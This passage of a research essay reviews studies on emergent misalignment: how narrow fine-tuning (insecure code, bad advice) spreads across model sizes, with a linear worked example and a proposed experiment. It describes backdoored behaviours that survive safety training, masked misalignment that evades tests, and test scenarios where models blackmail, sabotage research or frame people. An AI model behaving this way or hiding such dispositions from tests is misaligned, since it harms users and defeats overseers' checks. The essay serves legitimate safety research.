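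The broadest recent comparison found no clear relationship between model size and how far narrow training spreads. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and several kinds of bad advice. They tested eight behaviors separately, among them deception, discrimination, flattery and help with dangerous activities. To make the test of spread stricter, they excluded questions on the same subject as the training data.

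Their measure adjusts for how badly a model behaved to begin with:

shift = (rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

A model that deceives 60% of the time before training and 80% afterward has a shift of 0.5, because its score moved halfway from 60% to the worst possible score of 100%. The table shows each model's average shift and the change in its share of coherent answers.

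| Model | Parameters | Average shift | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 0.001 | −0.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12B | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4B | 0.217 | −16.7 |

The two Gemma 3 models shifted by almost the same amount despite a threefold difference in size. In the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model changed slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter one, the reverse of what Chua and colleagues found for medical advice. Both studies used Qwen3 models with the same names and sizes, so the disagreement must come from the datasets, the training settings or the behaviors tested.

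Some of the scores are hard to interpret. Domingues and colleagues ignored incoherent answers, and Qwen3-8B produced many more of these after training, so its score is based on fewer and possibly unusual answers. Ministral lost almost 7 points on capability tests, which could account for some of its large shift, since a less capable model also makes more factual errors. Qwen3.8-27B may have barely changed because its unusual design left LoRA with less of the network to modify. The researchers trained each model once per dataset and used the same learning rate for all models.

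The study also found that, averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0% on the original eight questions but a shift of 0.18 on the separate test for discrimination. None of these models has more than 70 billion parameters, so the 0% rate is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the effects of training on insecure code rarely spread in smaller models. But the shift in discrimination, like the loss of truthfulness in their 8-billion-parameter models, suggests that these effects may spread in ways the usual questions don't detect.

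A different kind of training did have a stronger effect in larger models. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own outputs. They used 20 harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely, and added a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent". Over many rounds, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from complying with 31% of a separate set of harmful requests to complying with as many as 97%, while its performance on mathematics and following instructions held steady. The problem was more severe in larger models, across Qwen3 sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

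This is evidence that a change in disposition can go further in a larger model, but it concerns compliance with harmful requests rather than emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to comply with harmful requests behaved very differently from those trained on insecure code.

### When the narrow behavior comes first

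Developers may also apply safety training to a model that already has an unwanted narrow behavior. Low forgetting is then a disadvantage, because the model may retain that behavior.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues studied models with a harmful behavior that appeared only in response to a trigger. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the behavior survived all the standard safety training they tried, and that one method made it harder to detect. The behavior was most persistent in their largest models.

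*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes a more general tendency for models to return toward their pretraining behavior when further training disturbs their alignment. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data, although the paper leaves the exact relationship with size to future work.

A newer experiment covered a wider range of sizes but could not determine the trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Safety training quickly removed a hidden behavior when the researchers knew its trigger, but when they didn't, the behavior survived at four of the five sizes.

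Emergent misalignment can be removed with little further training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Training it on secure code reduced its misalignment rate to 0% after 30 steps and 120 examples. This result comes from one model, so it does not show whether larger models are easier or harder to repair.

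The difference may come from where each behavior appears. Emergent misalignment affects answers to ordinary questions, so training on ordinary good examples directly corrects it. A hidden behavior stays inactive during safety training that never includes its trigger, so gradient descent has no error to correct. Such training can remove the behavior only by accident, to the extent that the model processes prompts with and without the trigger similarly. A contained behavior may therefore be harder to remove than one that has spread.

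## Why a model can forget little and still change its disposition

It is tempting to expect a large model that keeps its old abilities through fine-tuning to keep its old dispositions too. The argument has four steps:

1. Larger models forget less.
2. They forget less because different tasks overlap less inside them.
3. Larger models keep dispositions on different subjects apart in the same way.
4. Narrow fine-tuning therefore changes a large model's disposition only on the subject it covers.

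The evidence that larger models forget less is fairly consistent for pretrained image models and mixed for language models. The link with overlap is only a correlation. Even if both claims hold, we can't conclude that larger models contain the effects of fine-tuning unless they also separate dispositions.

### The case for containment

The best reason to think that larger models better protect both abilities and dispositions comes from lazy training, in which training on one input changes the output for another only if their gradients are similar. This applies whether the output shows an ability or a disposition. If gradients for different subjects are less similar in larger models, fine-tuning on one subject should therefore change both abilities and dispositions less on other subjects.

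Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a pattern of this kind. They fine-tuned six models of 14 billion to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. They then gave each model 822 real user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for harmfulness. For each prompt they also computed

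distance = 1 − cosine similarity

between the original model's activations on that prompt and its average activations on the training prompts. The further a prompt lay from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

The correlation overstates how well distance would predict a single answer, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and comes from the layer where it was strongest. It may also partly reflect that open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets. That cannot explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no such tendency.

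*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* points out that emergent misalignment may also be partly a kind of forgetting. A chat model learned its harmless behavior in an earlier stage of training. If narrow fine-tuning undoes some of that training, the model may fall back toward its pretrained behavior, and a model that forgets less should stay safer. The evidence for this is thin so far. On 1,414 ordinary questions, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores correlated with the pretrained models' scores at 0.30 on average, which would account for only about 9% of the variation.

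The argument as a whole also has clear counterexamples. For instance, Costa and Vicente trained four large models on insecure code, and the models became much less aligned without losing detectable accuracy on MMLU.

### A linear example

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each prompt as

x = a · (its topic) + b · (a feature shared by all assistant replies)

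The features all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and a and b are their strengths. The model's tendency to give a harmful answer is w · x, where w is a list of weights. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has to raise this score by 1 on medical prompts. In a linear model, gradient descent finds the smallest change in the weights that does so:

Δw = x_medical / (a² + b²)

Part of this change falls on the medical feature and part on the shared one. A financial prompt contains the shared feature, so its score rises too, by

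Δw · x_financial = b² / (a² + b²)

If the topic and the shared feature are equally strong (a = b), the financial score rises by 0.5. If the topic is three times as strong as the shared feature, the score rises by 0.1.

If the model's knowledge of finance depends only on the financial feature, that knowledge does not change, because Δw has no component along that feature. Multiple-choice tests can come close to this situation, because a shift that raises the scores of all four options equally does not change which option scores highest. Forgetting can therefore be zero while the disposition on finance moves half as far as the disposition on medicine.

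An ability that does depend on the shared feature would get worse. Instruction following may be one such ability, since almost every conversation calls for it. That could be why instruction-following scores fell so much further than MMLU scores in Joshi and colleagues' tool-use run.

The same algebra covers two other kinds of training. If the bad advice covers n topics, the score on a new topic rises by

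n b² / (a² + n b²)

If the bad advice covers one topic and the training data also hold the model's answers steady on m others, the rise on a new topic is

b² / (a² + (m + 1) b²)

The last row of the table compares the smallest weight change that produces the medical behavior with the smallest one that produces it without any spread.

| | a = b | a = 2b | a = 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace overlap between two topics | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
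| Spread to a new topic after training on one | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Spread after training on ten topics | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Spread after training on one, with ten others held steady | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Extra weight change needed for no spread | 41% | 12% | 5% |

Trace overlap squares the similarity between two inputs, so it can make a weak shared feature look negligible. In the last column the overlap is only 0.01, yet training on ten topics transfers more than half of the behavior to an eleventh, because all ten push the shared feature in the same direction while each pushes its own feature only once. This may be one reason Betley and colleagues saw little misalignment in models trained on only 500 different examples of insecure code.

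Size could change the ratio of a to b in either direction. A larger model may represent topics more distinctly, which would raise a and reduce spread. It may also have a clearer general notion of harmful advice, or of what sort of assistant it is, which would raise b. If a small model has a = 3b and a large one has a = b, the behavior spreads five times as far in the large one, though neither forgets any finance. In image experiments, Ramasesh and colleagues found less overlap in larger pretrained models, but they compared classes such as birds and trucks, so we can't infer from their results how strongly a language model's replies share a disposition.

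The example simplifies by keeping the features fixed, whereas fine-tuning may create new ones. It also assumes that the trained behavior spreads from the start, in proportion to how much the model has learned. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, however, most affected models had nearly finished learning to write insecure code before they became misaligned elsewhere. A threshold could explain some of that delay, because a model may keep giving its usual answer while the score for a harmful one rises, then switch when the harmful answer scores higher.

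### Why training tends toward the broad solution

In the example, a contained behavior takes a larger change in the weights than one that spreads. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They wanted to know why training on a narrow task can make models broadly misaligned, a result that experts had failed to predict in a survey.

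The researchers first tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally, which proved difficult. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not help much. The misalignment still spread when there were five good examples for every bad one. It disappeared when there were twelve, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

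A KL penalty worked better. The researchers added it to the usual training loss:

L_total = L_medical + λ · KL(original model, fine-tuned model)

They measured the KL divergence on advice about subjects other than medicine, so training was penalized for changing those answers but not the medical ones. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A model can therefore learn a narrow solution.

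The broad solution still reached a lower loss on the medical examples with a smaller change in the weights, even after the researchers rescaled each solution to the size that worked best for it. It was also more stable, since random noise in the trained weights raised its loss more slowly. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back to broad misalignment.

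The linear example explains the smaller weight change but not the drift. In that example, both solutions fit the medical data perfectly, so no gradient would pull a model away from the narrow one. In the real model, the narrow solution fit worse. The researchers suggest, but have not established, that this is because a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to recognize medical questions, and the loss heavily penalizes rare, confident mistakes.

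Suppose a broadly misaligned model assigns the bad answer a probability of 95% on every question. Its average loss is −ln 0.95, or 0.05 nats. A narrow model assigns the bad answer 98% on 19 questions out of 20, but only 10% on the twentieth, because it misclassifies a question about jaw pain as a dental question. Its loss is lower on most questions, but its average loss is higher, at 0.13 nats.

If this explanation is right, larger models should be more likely to contain the change, because they probably recognize subjects more reliably. If the narrow model misjudged the subject of only one question in 200, its loss would be 0.03 nats, lower than the broad model's. The medical experiment used a single 48-layer model, so it cannot show whether size has this effect.

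The strength of the penalty also mattered. With a weak penalty, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the weights it had learned. The broad change was already present, but too weak to affect the answers. A score of zero on a test for broad misalignment can therefore mean that the misalignment is masked rather than absent, as can happen with tests of old abilities.

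KL penalties also reduce ordinary forgetting, as the LoRA experiments on Qwen 2.5 showed, but a penalty directly protects only the kind of text it is applied to. A penalty that keeps a model's predictions steady on encyclopedia articles may preserve its knowledge but still let its answers to personal questions change. A developer who uses such a penalty should not take good knowledge scores as a sign that the model's disposition is intact.

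### What different prompts have in common

If a shared component carries behavior from one topic to another, it should be visible in the model's activations. The researchers behind *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for signs of one in Qwen 2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. They recorded activations on training prompts and unrelated test prompts, and computed

shift = activation after fine-tuning − activation before

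for each. The shifts on the two kinds of prompt were moderately to highly similar. At the last token of the prompt, test prompts that had overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning also shifted in more similar directions. The original activations predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions, so much of the unevenness in emergent misalignment was already present in the model before the narrow training began.

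These results fit the linear example, but they are correlations, and a shift in how a model represents a prompt need not produce a harmful answer. They also don't show what the prompts have in common. It could be, for example, the assistant's general character or the fixed text that surrounds every prompt. Chat models use the same special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, whatever the subject. Fine-tuning could tie the new behavior to the model's internal state at those tokens, and every later conversation would then contain the cue for it.

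The shared-token idea is still a hypothesis. The overlap at the last token is compatible with it, but that token also gathers information about the whole question. Researchers could test the idea by training a model with one set of markers and evaluating it with another set that it already understands. If the markers carry the behavior across subjects, misalignment on unrelated questions should fall sharply with the new set. If it stays the same, the shared component lies somewhere else.

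There may also be several shared components. Soligo and colleagues report that models misaligned by different datasets converge on the same activation direction, which researchers can use to increase or reduce misaligned behavior. Li and colleagues found that models converge this way only when their datasets are similar. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had −0.04, which is close to perpendicular. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

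The format of the training data also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as coding exercises and insecure code as requests for advice, keeping the content the same. The code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Most test questions for emergent misalignment are conversational, so conversational training data probably resemble them more closely.

In the linear example, this means that b varies between pairs of inputs, even within one model. This variation might also help explain why the effect of size seems to depend on the dataset, if insecure code and conversation share more in large models than in small ones.

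### When training stays narrow

Other experiments show that a model can learn a behavior but display it mainly in the context where it was trained, depending on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on examples that carried some trait, such as a habit of answering in German or a degree of misalignment. The examples also had the same kind of task and the same incidental cue in the prompt. In most of the experiments, models trained only on these examples hardly acquired the trait. When the researchers added examples of the same task without the cue or the trait, the models acquired the trait but showed it mainly when the cue was present.

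Their explanation resembles the linear example. In the original data the task and the cue always occur together, so the data don't show which one goes with the trait. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the one that goes with it. When a and b both equal 1, holding ten other topics steady cuts the spread from 0.50 to 0.08, as in the table, and raises the weight on the trained topic's own feature from 0.50 to 0.92. Contrasting data can therefore keep a behavior from spreading while also strengthening it.

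If a change is contained in this way, a safety test without the cue would find almost nothing. Screening the training data one part at a time could also fail, since examples that have little effect alone can matter once they are mixed with others. The clean data generally had to resemble the original task, and unrelated instruction data had a weaker effect or none.

The results seem to conflict with the medical experiment of Soligo and colleagues, in which good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad advice to medicine. The difference may be due to the cues, since Clarke and colleagues mostly used one that was identical in every example, which a model can recognize without error. "Medical" is a fuzzier category, and if the explanation based on rare mistakes is right, that fuzziness alone would make a narrow rule harder to learn.

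Training a model to behave well in some situations can also fail to improve its behavior in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports results on tests where a model acting on its own can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced its misalignment rate on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the training responses to include more reasoning about ethics brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. But training on scenarios so close to the tests did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits.

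The researchers got better results from a very different dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. With 3 million tokens of it, they matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broad audit. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

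Lindsey (2026) describes a similar difficulty at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, where attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's summary of experience, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found for test-like scenarios.

Training on bad advice spreads to other behavior much more easily than training on good conduct, and part of the reason may be that it requires a larger change in the model. The size of an update depends on the model's error on the new examples. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the test scenarios, so many of the good examples probably led to little correction. A well-behaved model trained on harmful medical advice has a large error on almost every example. This would also fit the finding that fuller ethical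 reasoning worked better, because that reasoning was further from the model's default output.

The content of the training examples also matters. A model trained to refuse blackmail in one kind of story can learn to do so from the details of that story. Advice on many different dilemmas has fewer details in common, so training on it has to use more general features. The ten-topic row in the linear example shows the same effect. Developers are trying to control which features the training uses, whether they want a good disposition to spread or a bad habit to stay contained.

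### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates model size. Li and colleagues used models of several sizes to see whether the same pattern recurred, and Clarke and colleagues used two small models from different families. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two classes of Claude model, and say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. The experiments show that how far a behavior spreads depends heavily on the training data, so it is risky to infer anything about size from models trained on different datasets.

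Among the studies that compare model sizes, Domingues and colleagues came close to what is needed, because they measured both capability and disposition. But they used the same learning rate for every model, so models of different sizes may not have learned the narrow task equally well.

A better test would take four or five sizes from one model family and measure forgetting and spread in the same runs. Ideally, the models would have the same number of pretraining tokens per parameter, so that they did not differ in spare capacity because some had seen more text for their size. A second set of models, all trained on the same amount of text, would show whether that ratio mattered. Each model would learn the same narrow behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, at many learning rates. Matching runs on good medical advice would serve as the control.

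To compare models that have learned the behavior equally well, as measured on new medical questions, the researchers could use an equivalent of the forgetting frontier for dispositions:

spread frontier(b) = the lowest spread among all runs and checkpoints with a narrow-task score of at least b

where spread is the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated questions, minus the rate in the control model. For forgetting, the researchers could count right answers that turned wrong and measure the rise in loss on pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, they would also record how much the medical prompts overlap with the prompts in each test.

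The three explanations make different predictions:

| If this explanation is right | Forgetting in larger models | Spread in larger models | Best predictor of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models separate abilities and dispositions alike | Lower | Lower | Overlap between topics |
| Dispositions depend on a shared feature | Lower | The same or higher | Strength of the shared feature |
| Earlier differences came from training strength | The same | The same | How far training moved the outputs |

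The good and bad medical answers should match in length and format. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained the effect. With lengths equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The researchers should also check beforehand that even the smallest model can tell the good answers from the bad.

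Any model that looks contained would need further tests for masking. The researchers could scale up its trained weights, as in the medical experiment with the KL penalty, and ask it unrelated questions in the format of the training data. They would need about 900 independent answers from each model to reliably distinguish a 20% misalignment rate from a 15% one. They would also need several training runs at each size, because rates can vary considerably between random seeds.
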